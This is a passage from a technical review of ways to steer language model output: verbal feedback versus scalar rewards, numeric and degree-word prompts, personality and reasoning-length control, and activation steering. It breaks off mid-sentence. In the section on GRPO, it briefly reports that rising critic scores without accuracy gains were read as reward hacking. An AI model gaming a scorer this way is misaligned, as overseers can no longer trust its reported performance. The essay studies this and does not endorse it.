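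The sentences came from templates filled in from the same ratings, so they contained no more information about an individual answer than "Good" and "Bad" did. Their wording varied and they sometimes named the task, which may explain the small advantage. A few of the listed templates pair the better answer with a negative description, such as "you are an unhelpful assistant". These may be misprints, but if the team trained on them, they could have weakened the version trained on sentences. Neither model used arbitrary tokens, so the ablation only compares shorter and longer English feedback.

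### What a single score leaves out

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train on written comments instead of templates. They argue that turning a comment into a number loses information. For example, one critic might call an answer redundant but correct, another might call a different answer compact but full of typos, and both comments could become a reward of 0.8. A model that learned from the number would treat the two answers as equivalent.

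Another objection to scores is that some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious numeric value. Scores are also hard to keep consistent across tasks, because praise is easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a difficult programming task.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, calculate how much information could be lost by using a score instead of verbal feedback. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could carry up to 17,600 bits. Ordinary language carries far less than that maximum because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. Ye and colleagues also note that the usable information may be much smaller.

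These arguments apply more to a single score than to numeric scores in general. SteerLM's separate scores for correctness and verbosity would distinguish a redundant answer from an inaccurate one, and five scores with five levels each allow 3,125 combinations. Verbal feedback is more useful for faults that none of the scores were designed to measure.

The loss may also matter less when users always want the best answer, because a score can't confuse different faults in an answer that has none. But Ye and colleagues point out that many good answers can share the top score and still differ in quality. They simulated a model that chooses among 200 tokens, with target probabilities that form two smooth peaks. When they rounded the rewards to five levels, the model gave every token with the top reward the same probability. Training directly on the target reproduced the peaks. Both methods did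 equally well when the target only separated right tokens from wrong ones. However, the simulation gives direct training the exact target, so it doesn't test whether written feedback would convey that target.

### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues call their model a feedback-conditional policy, "policy" being the term in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses actions. It uses ordinary conditional training, with the comment as the control signal. For mathematics, the offline stage has four steps:

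1. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B writes eight answers to each problem.
2. The researchers drop problems for which all eight answers are right or all are wrong. They keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
3. GPT-5-nano, which also receives the correct final answer, comments on both.
4. Qwen learns to produce each answer given the problem and the comment, which stands between two new marker tokens.

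The online stage starts from this model and repeats a loop:

1. The researchers put a favourable comment from the training data before each problem.
2. The model writes four answers.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a new comment on each answer.
4. The model learns to produce each answer given its new comment, not the comment in the original request.

Suppose a model is asked for a "correct and clear" answer, and two of its four answers are wrong. The wrong answers enter the training data with comments such as "incorrect and incomplete", while the right ones keep favourable comments. The model therefore learns to associate praise with answers that are better, on average, than the four it gave. Quark relabels its new samples in the same way, but with tokens instead of comments.

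In theory, the offline stage could be enough. Luo and colleagues prove that if feedback is perfectly reliable, an ideal model asked for a correct answer will always give one, provided the original model sometimes solves the problem. But a network can't identify which answer would receive a comment such as "correct and clear" unless it can solve the problem, and the comment doesn't teach it how.

The comments in these experiments were also much less detailed than the argument about lost information might suggest. GPT-5-nano wrote them under instructions to summarise each answer using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where the answer went wrong. A typical comment was "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion." A few scores for correctness, clarity and length could convey most of this information.

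### Results against scalar methods

Luo and colleagues compared their method with two that use scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards wrong answers and trains on the rest. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average scores more likely. GPT-5-nano produced GRPO's scores in the same response as the comments. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, three general reasoning benchmarks and the instruction-following test IFEval.

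| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Filtering by correctness | 30.4 | 44.6 | 37.5 |
| Feedback, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 | 38.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 | 38.5 |
| Filtering, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 | 38.8 |
| Feedback, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 | 39.0 |

On mathematics and general reasoning, the offline stage did slightly worse than filtering. With the online stage, the feedback model matched the best scalar method on each measure. Its 0.3-point lead over GRPO on mathematics is too small to matter, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and one more correct answer on either would raise the average by 0.7 points.

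The result also depends heavily on training settings. The feedback model averaged 35.3 on mathematics with 512 problems in each online round and one update per round, and 38.7 with 2,048 problems and four updates. This 3.4-point difference is more than ten times the model's lead over GRPO.

Luo and colleagues say their method works without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering, but in these experiments they used correctness to choose the answers for the offline stage and GPT-5-nano's scores to select the favourable comments. The experiments show that a model can learn about as well from comments as from scores, but they do not show that developers can do without scores altogether.

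Comparing the feedback model with GRPO and filtering doesn't isolate the format of the control signal. GRPO and filtering use scores to decide which answers to make more likely, and their models receive no score when a user asks a question. The feedback model therefore differs in both the kind of information it receives and how it learns. A direct test would keep the feedback method but replace each comment with GPT-5-nano's score from 0 to 10, then ask for a 10 at test time. The data for this test already existed, since GPT-5-nano wrote a score alongside every comment.

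The same comments were also used for critique fine-tuning, in which a model learns to write the comment when given the answer. This lowered accuracy on mathematics from the base model's 27.0% to 9.1%. The vagueness of the comments is probably part of the reason, since critique fine-tuning can work well with detailed critiques. Comments that tell a model little about how to solve a problem can still be useful as labels for its solutions.

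GPT-5-nano also scored GRPO's answers higher later in training, although the answers were no more accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their own method avoids reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system. But GRPO's accuracy on mathematics doesn't seem to have fallen as its scores rose, so this is weak evidence of a practical advantage for their method.

### How closely the answers match the feedback

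After the model was trained on feedback, the researchers tested whether it used the comments by giving it four different ones on the MATH500 mathematics problems.

| Comment in the prompt | Correct answers | Answers containing code | Length compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 1.0 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 2.4 |
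| Correct, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 1.2 |
| Correct and clear, but slightly verbose with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 1.1 |

The model learned to respond to the comments. Its accuracy fell by 51 points when the comment was negative, and it still gave good answers when the comment was positive, despite having been trained on bad ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no training on such comments, stayed between 76.2% and 77.5% accuracy and never used code.

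Control over individual attributes was much less precise. The comment about code produced the most code, but more than half of the answers given with the negative comment also contained code, even though that comment didn't mention it. Asking for code lowered accuracy to 53.9%, compared with 63.8% for the base model, although the comment described a correct answer. The base model may have tended to use code in its weaker answers, so the trained model could have learned to associate code with mistakes. The negative comment also produced the longest answers, even though another comment asked for verbosity.

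The main promise of Luo and colleagues' method is that a model can combine what it learns from mixed comments. They compare such a model to an image generator that has seen bananas on tables and men surfing, and can then draw a surfing banana. Similarly, a model trained on "correct but verbose" and "wrong but concise" answers should be able to write one that is correct and concise. The experiments don't test this compositional generalisation, because the training data already contained purely positive comments. A test would remove every answer praised for both qualities from the training data, then ask the model for both.

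The comments at test time also came from the training data, so the experiments don't show whether a paraphrase such as "no mistakes, please, and keep it short" would produce the same behaviour as "accurate and concise". Varied training comments should help with paraphrases, as varied commands did for GPT-2.

### Casual comments and comments about length

Most real feedback is less orderly than a reviewer's summary, so GPT-5-nano also wrote comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." Training on these comments in both stages lowered average accuracy on mathematics from 35.3 to 32.8, still 5.8 points above the base model. The comparison used the smaller online rounds.

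Real users might be less helpful than these simulated ones. GPT-5-nano had the correct answer in its prompt when it wrote the casual comments, although the instructions told it to react only to the model's answer. Its praise may therefore have been more reliable than praise from someone who didn't know the answer. The 2.5-point loss mostly reflects informal wording and fewer details, and leaves out much of the harm from mistaken feedback.

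When favourable comments in the online stage included requests for concise answers, the answers became shorter over time and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which short answers receive praise for being concise, and training on them makes later answers even shorter. After they removed comments about length, answers grew steadily longer, as they usually do when reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning.

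The extra detail in a comment can be a disadvantage. A prompt for an answer that would earn praise may also ask for brevity, which can make a hard problem harder to solve. A score for correctness alone would avoid this, but a general quality score could still reward brevity in a way the number doesn't reveal.

### When free comments fail

Abadal Lloret and colleagues had earlier tried free-form comments in their experiments on summaries, where fixed phrases such as "Excellent" had beaten Quark's tokens. They replaced the phrases with comments of up to ten words, written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, on each summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence. The resulting model was no better than the one they started with, winning 51% of comparisons against it. It won only 33% against the standard reinforcement-learning model, well below the result with fixed phrases.

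Abadal Lloret and colleagues think unreliable feedback was partly responsible, since GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory judgments of the same summary. The fixed phrases came from a reward model trained on human preferences, so the source of the judgments changed along with their format. The experiment shows that more words don't help if the judgments behind them are poor, but it can't show that free comments are worse than fixed phrases. Luo and colleagues used a newer critic with access to the correct answers, which probably explains some of their greater success.

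In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones too. They conclude that it is still unclear when verbal feedback makes training more efficient or produces a better model.

### Feedback that disappears after training

Much of the work from 2026 uses comments to train models, not as control signals for users to supply. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes two methods. In one, a model revises its answer after reading feedback, then learns to give the improved answer at the first attempt. In the other, the model learns to predict the feedback alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) combines scores and comments in training to make models better at imitating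 people. The trained models are used in the usual way at test time.

Ye and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of scalar and verbal feedback, because the same judge produced both using the same criteria. In the scalar version, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and GRPO trained the model on these ratings. In the verbal version, the judge turned its assessment into general advice, such as using concrete sensory details in travel writing. A copy of the model read this advice, and the model in training learned to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the advice.

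The researchers trained two models on 7,500 requests from real users, each with two different judges, and tested them on four unfamiliar benchmarks. The verbal version did better than the scalar version in 14 of the 16 comparisons and tied in one. In a separate check with Qwen3-8B, the verbal version improved less on training requests but more on new ones. These results are some of the better evidence that verbal feedback helps a model in new contexts. But matching another model's probabilities also keeps the trained model closer to its original behaviour than training for a high score does, which could explain the results too.

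Ye and colleagues then varied the copy's input in experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first score below measures answer quality on new requests similar to those in training.

| Training | Quality of answers | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| GRPO on scores from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| One of ten fixed pieces of advice | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The marking criteria, with no feedback on the answer | 68.1 | 65.6 |
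| The judge's full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| General advice based on the critique | 68.6 | 68.8 |

Feedback chosen from ten fixed pieces of advice carries at most 3.3 bits, the same as a score from 1 to 10, and it did worse than the scores. Words therefore had no advantage when both formats had the same information limit. This is only a rough test of format, because "improve factual accuracy" and a 7 convey different things and the two versions learned in different ways.

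The marking criteria alone produced most of the gain, although they contained nothing about the model's answer. General advice added only half a point to the quality score, and the full critique did slightly worse than the criteria. Much of the benefit may therefore come from describing what a good answer would contain, not from detailed comments on the model's mistakes. The full critique also lowered the IFEval score by 3.4 points, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the copy's tendency to respond to a critique by evaluating answers instead of writing them.

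## Numbers and degree words in prompts

Most people who use a language model can't train it, so they write instructions such as "be slightly more formal" or "humour: 3 out of 4" in a prompt. An ordinary model has to work out the scale using only the ratings and degree words it saw in general training, whereas a SteerLM model has seen many responses labelled with each score.

The model may get the order wrong and write a less funny text for a 3 than for a 2. It may also get the order right but the amounts wrong, for example by filling the text with jokes at every level above 0. A model is well calibrated if it gets the amounts right.

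### Five levels of a single style

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested whether models get the order of levels right for humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality. Their prompts asked for a level from 0 to 4, written as a fraction like "1/4". The prompts defined 0/4 in words as no presence of the concept and 4/4 as the maximum, but didn't define the three levels in between. The team didn't test degree words.

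Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B each did three tasks, with 75 examples per task. They argued for a claim, continued a story, or turned a few items of data into text. For each example, the model wrote one text at every level. GPT-4.1 then compared the texts two at a time and picked the one with more of the concept, which gave a ranking of all five. The researchers measured how well this ranking matched the requested levels with Spearman's rank correlation. For five texts without ties, it is

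ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20

where d is the difference between a text's requested rank and its judged rank. Some possible results for humour are below.

| Requested levels, from least to most funny in the judge's ranking | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2, 0, 3, 4 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3, 0 | 32 | −0.6 |

Random rankings have an average correlation of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation measures the order of the texts but not calibration, so a model could score 1.0 even if its level 4 story were barely funnier than its level 0 story. Three people also checked six of the judge's rankings each and agreed with the judge in 14 of 18 checks, counting partial agreement as half.

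When the prompt asked for one concept, Gemma and Qwen averaged at least 0.89 on every concept in stories. Clarity was much harder in the other tasks, where Gemma scored 0.52 on arguments and 0.15 on data. These models probably write clearly by default, and a sentence built from three facts can't vary much in clarity.

### Two styles at once

Labroo and colleagues then asked for two concepts in the same prompt, such as humour at 2/4 and persuasiveness at 4/4. They varied one concept from 0 to 4 while holding the second fixed, repeated this for each level of the second, and averaged the results. The table shows the correlations for stories, first with one concept alone and then with the second added.

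| Concept measured | Second concept | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Persuasiveness | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | Humour | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity | Politeness | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness | Clarity | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Formality | Assertiveness | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
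| Assertiveness | Formality | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.91 |

All 18 correlations fell, as did 52 of the 54 across the three tasks. The size of the drop varied greatly by model. Qwen's correlation for humour fell only slightly, and the change isn't statistically significant, while Llama's fell by more than half. With a second concept, Llama's correlations for clarity averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so its rankings look random.

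An example from Llama shows how this happens. Asked to describe a member of a Georgia team at humour level 0, the model wrote a plain sentence. At the maximum level, it compared his team spirit to the peach cobbler at a local diner. When the prompt also asked for persuasiveness at 3/4, the peach cobbler appeared even at humour level 0. Mentioning a second style seems to have made the model write more colourfully in general.

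Labroo and colleagues chose pairs of concepts that people can tell apart, and they conclude that the models have trouble combining styles. But distinct concepts can still compete within a short text. For example, softening a criticism to be polite can make it less clear. The prompts with two concepts were also longer and contained two scales, which may have confused the smaller models. Larger models, which the experiment didn't include, might do better.

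In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, using instructions such as "make this slightly more formal". They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no degree word for changes in between.

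They separated errors in the amount of change from side effects. If a user wants a text 0.4 harder to read and equally formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal, the change in difficulty is 0.1 too small and the added formality is a side effect.

- The error in the amount is (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The side effect is 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71, the unwanted change as a share of the total change.

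In the main test, which changed three attributes at once, Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest median side effect of the models tested, at 0.718. This measure counts both changes to attributes the user wanted to leave alone and changes to the right attributes in the wrong proportions. In a simpler test, though, asking only for harder-to-read text also made the text more formal. The same model made larger overall errors when asked for text that was harder to read and less formal (0.535) than when asked to raise or lower difficulty and formality together (0.404).

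Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on requests to change one attribute. On new texts, its average error on such requests fell from 0.300 to 0.119. They then tested it on requests for two changes, which this training hadn't included. The gap in side effects between opposed and matching changes shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because the side effects of matching changes rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Those of opposed changes fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues nevertheless take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. The untrained model had also copied the source text on 13% of single requests, which kept its side effects low and complicates the comparison.

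### Ten degree words and one action

Numbers have a clear order, but people can disagree about whether "considerably" is more than "substantially". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten such words, from "slightly" to "drastically", on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model could change the percentage of time an imaginary team spent on each of three tasks. A typical request was "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation." Half of the 6,620 runs used the model's most likely output at each step, and the other half used some randomness.

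The table gives the median share of time for innovation when the prompt didn't mention the current share. It covers 300 runs without added randomness.

| Degree word | Median share |
|---|---|
| Moderately | 45% |
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 65% or more |
| Drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The ten words produced five different medians, only one fewer than the six tiers into which Tabach had sorted them. The rank correlation between a word's expected strength and the model's choice was 0.845. "Slightly" and "marginally" are near-synonyms, so paraphrase generalisation requires treating them the same. The response to "moderately" is more clearly a mistake, since the word led to less time than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have read it as an instruction to keep things moderate.

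Every prompt in the experiment included a degree word, so 50% could be the model's default for any request to increase something. The experiment also didn't test people, who might treat many of these words as equivalent too.

Tabach then included the current share in the prompt, at ten values from 0% to 89%. When the share was 0% or 5%, the median final share was about 40 points higher with the stronger words than with the weaker ones. The gap was 5 points at 50%, and at 75% all ten words led to 80%. The starting share explained 78% of the variation in the ranks of the final shares, and the word explained 8% in a separate test. Those percentages exaggerate the role of the starting share, because any model that obeys a request to increase 75% has to end up above 75%. The convergence on 80% is better evidence that the effect of the words depends on the situation.

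When the starting share was 89%, close to the limit, some words had little or no effect. The model made no change in any of the 30 runs with "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", or in 29 of the 30 with "dramatically". It usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. But it did make a change in 28 of the 30 runs with "drastically", with a median result of 91.2%, so a user who treats "dramatically" and "drastically" as synonyms would get different results from them.

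When Tabach asked for an exact share instead, the model always set it correctly. The prompt already contained the answer, though, so this result doesn't show that numbers work better than words. A fairer comparison with words would use a numeric scale, as in "increase innovation by 3 on a scale from 0 to 10", which still leaves the model to choose the share.

### Calibrating the scale for each model

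Developers can choose phrases by measuring their effects. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They tested 20 descriptions of each attribute on a set of questions and kept the sequence that gave the most even steps in intensity. These prompts worked about as well as changing the strength of an edit to the model's internal activations.

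The best phrases differed between models. For level 3 of formality on a scale from 0 to 9, the selected phrase was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and apparently "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4's average calibration error over the attributes other than conciseness was 0.60 with phrases chosen for it, 1.42 with phrases chosen for other models, and 1.63 with a fixed list of adverbs from "extremely not" to "extremely". The last figure may be partly due to unnatural English such as "extremely not formal". These models are old, but the comparison shows that a verbal scale tuned on one model can be wrong for another.

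*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) leaves less to the model's interpretation by defining five levels of reading difficulty as ranges on four standard readability formulas. A program can then measure whether a text is at the right level. Pilot texts were usually too short, especially at the easier levels, so the system multiplies the requested word count by a factor for each level before it writes the prompt. If texts at some level were usually a fifth too short, a factor of 1.25 would turn a request for 200 words into one for 250.

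*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), a study of explanations at five levels of complexity, tried both generic levels and named audiences during prompt development. It settled on audiences, from a college student to a senior researcher. A named audience tells the model more than a position on a scale does, because it also suggests which terms need explaining.

### Personality as a score or a description

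Personality researchers have used both words and numbers to set trait levels in prompts. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) sets nine levels with qualifiers such as "very" and "extremely", and *SAC* (2025) gives each number from 1 to 5 its own adjectives. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) comes closest to comparing numbers and words directly. The Big Five are the standard traits in personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

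Cho and Cheong tried to make Alpaca-7B show as much of one trait as possible. Three kinds of prompt used only words. The first named the trait ("You are an extraverted person"), the second listed three related words, and the third contained a description generated from keywords. The numeric prompts defined the trait, described typical behaviour and assigned a score of 100 out of 100. The model then answered a 1,000-item personality questionnaire that scored each trait from 1 to 5.

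| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 3.61 | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.01 |
| Name of the trait | 3.17 | 3.19 | 2.85 | 3.11 | 2.83 |
| Three related words | 3.53 | 3.12 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 2.69 |
| Generated description | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Short description and score | 4.26 | 4.19 | 4.37 | 4.03 | 2.73 |
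| Detailed description and score | 4.15 | 4.14 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 2.66 |
| Both descriptions and score | 4.06 | 3.85 | 4.08 | 3.87 | 2.60 |

On every trait except neuroticism, all three numeric prompts beat all three verbal ones. But the numeric prompts also used different descriptions, so the number may not have caused the difference. A test that isolates the number's effect would keep the description the same and either replace "100 out of 100" with "extremely" or leave the degree out.

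The verbal prompts also did suspiciously badly. Telling the model it was extraverted lowered its extraversion score from 3.89 to 2.85, and 14 of the 15 scores with verbal prompts were lower than those without a prompt. Alpaca-7B is a weak model from 2023 that may have misinterpreted such short prompts, and a current model would probably not make this mistake. None of the prompts raised neuroticism, which Cho and Cheong attribute to safety training that discourages anxious or angry output.

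This comparison covers only the top of the scale. Another experiment, using newer models, tested the rest by setting one trait to ten values from 0 to 90 and holding the others at 50. With the short description, Phi-4 14B's questionnaire scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the requested values. Llama 3 8B was less reliable with the same kind of prompt, and its correlation for openness was 0.49 on one questionnaire and −0.24 on another. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good calibration, since scores that rose steadily from 3.0 to 3.2 could have a correlation of 1.

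Cho and Cheong compared scales with maximums of 10, 25, 50 and 100. After they converted all scores to the same range, the 10-point scale, the coarsest, usually gave the smallest error. Ratings out of ten are common in ordinary text, which may make them easier for a model to interpret.

The control was much weaker in conversation. Cho and Cheong gave pairs of agents random values for all five traits and asked other models which agent showed more of a given trait, or whether they were equal. The answers were right 35% to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Some pairs must have had similar values, and the judges may have missed real differences, so the result doesn't prove that the agents ignored their scores. Still, a model that describes itself as extraverted on a questionnaire may not act that way in a dialogue, and the agents also had to follow five scores at once.

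### A requested number of reasoning tokens

The length of a model's reasoning is easier to calibrate than its personality because a program can count tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow the instruction "Think for n tokens." They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a different random n between 100 and 4,000 for each prompt. The reward for an answer is

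r = c − 0.0003 · |n − m|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the requested length and m is the actual length. If the request is for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens earns 0. Correctness therefore matters far more than length, and a correct answer would have to miss the target by more than 3,333 tokens to earn less than that wrong one.

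Aggarwal and Welleck tested four lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens. The table shows how far the answers were from the requested length after 700 training steps and after another 500.

| Test questions | Mean error, 700 steps | Root-mean-square error, 700 steps | Mean error, 1,200 steps | Root-mean-square error, 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
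| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The mean error of 3% on mathematics makes the control look more precise than it is, because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. If the model wrote 800 tokens for one problem and 1,200 for another, both with a target of 1,000, the mean error would be zero. The root-mean-square error, in which long and short answers don't cancel out, was 18% before the extra training.

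The model had no length training on the other two kinds of question, so these results test a familiar signal in a new context. The model could still control its length, but with much larger errors. More training on mathematics then roughly halved the mean error on general reasoning, which suggests that the model was learning a general skill. The errors on general knowledge were largest when long reasoning was requested. Such questions rarely need it, so the model may have run out of useful things to write.

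Longer reasoning also improved the answers. On one problem about complex numbers, the model made an addition error with 512 tokens and answered 625.6, but with 3,600 tokens it reached the correct answer, 540. Extra training made the model more precise but slightly worse at high token counts.

In a variant for users who only want an upper limit, a correct answer earns

0.5 + 0.0003 · (n − m)

restricted to the range from 0 to 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer that uses the full 2,000 tokens allowed earns 0.5, and one that uses 1,000 earns 0.8. This version matched the accuracy of a comparable model with no length control, often with far fewer tokens than the exact version.

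All four test lengths were within the training range, and the wording of the instruction stayed the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would do with 10,000 tokens or with "keep your reasoning under a page". It also didn't test control tokens or verbal levels, although giving each of 3,901 possible lengths its own token would have been impractical.

### Low, medium and high effort

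Developers of released models have used numbers, words and tokens to control reasoning. NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both L1 rewards and the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens". Training used only five values of N, from 1,024 to 16,384, each double the one before. A user can ask for 6,000 tokens, but the model would have to interpolate between 4,096 and 8,192.

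OpenAI's gpt-oss models set their reasoning effort from the words "low", "medium" and "high" in the system prompt. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with the same three levels, each selected by a special token that marks the start and end of the reasoning. The tokens are named for thinking, thinking fast and thinking faster. Average length and performance rose with the level, and length varied most at high effort, perhaps because the model adapted to the difficulty of the problem. Neither developer compared words with special tokens on the same model.

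Effort labels are relative to the model and don't specify a fixed amount of reasoning. In an experiment where models choose their own effort, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes "low" to them as "the least thinking" and the top level as the most the model offers. The same label can also select a different level depending on the vendor. According to *Argo-Bench*, "medium" is the same setting as "high" for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and so is "low" for GLM 5.3 Flash. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, "extra-high" is the same as "high".

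*Bench the Weights* (2026) tested agents on finding and repairing faults in neural networks. Qwen 3.8 Max's results showed that more effort doesn't always raise the score. The scores for three of the models are below.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26% | 32% | 35% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17% | 17% | 26% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12% | 12% | 20% | 24% |

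GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at extra high. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since one model scored 18% and 28% in two runs at the same effort level.

An effort label can also make a model work longer without improving its score. One model worked for a median of 11 minutes at low effort and 18 at extra high, but scored 28% at low and 27% at extra high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked for 7 to 10 minutes at the two lower levels and 15 to 18 minutes at the two higher ones, and its score did rise.

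## Steering strengths, learned tokens and written instructions in combination

Most of the control signals so far reach the model through its input. Activation steering instead changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, its hidden state h. The developer picks a layer and replaces h with

h + αv

where the steering vector v is a list of the same length and the strength α is a single number. The control signal is thus a number multiplied by a direction. The direction stands for an attribute, such as politeness, and the number sets how much of it to add.

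The simplest way to find v is to take the average hidden state of texts with the attribute and subtract the average for texts without it. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for polite texts and (1, 1) for others. The steering vector would be (2, 0), and a strength of 0.5 would turn a state of (1, 4) into (2, 4). A negative strength would make the text less polite. Unlike a new token, v has some meaning from the start, because it comes from a difference the model already represents.

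### Steering vectors against prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, such as references to islands or forms of the word "write". For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. Most steering methods learned each concept from 72 responses that contained it and 72 that didn't. A judge model then gave each answer a separate score of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or 0 if any of them is 0. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

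| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the hidden states | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the model's weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompts worked much better on the larger model, while steering vectors worked no better on it. The comparison favours prompts, though, because each concept began as a written description that the prompts could use, whereas the vectors had to be derived from examples.

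Wu and colleagues found that a vector computed as the difference between averages detected concepts in a text about as accurately as a prompted language model. Adding the vector while the model was writing was the weak step. Higher strengths always made answers less relevant to the request, so the researchers tried 14 strengths and chose the best one for each concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. With labelled data to select and name the directions, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's performance. But LoRA did worse than prompts in the original comparison.

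A later test suggests that vectors suit broad requests better than precise ones. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) specified each aim at three levels of precision. For enthusiasm, the levels were enthusiasm in general, celebratory emphasis, and the word "hooray". The table averages their results for Gemma 2 9B over language features, personality and sentiment. Scores range from 0 to 4 and again combine the presence of the concept with relevance and fluency.

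| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference between averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages for the two vectors, but the pattern is the same. Vectors matched prompts on general aims but fell far behind on exact wording. A prompt can contain the required word, so the model only has to copy it. The simple vector adds the same push to every token, so it can't easily make one word appear once.

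Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts don't push evenly. They measured how much an instruction changed the hidden state at each token of an answer, and the change was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. They then trained a steering method to imitate this, using

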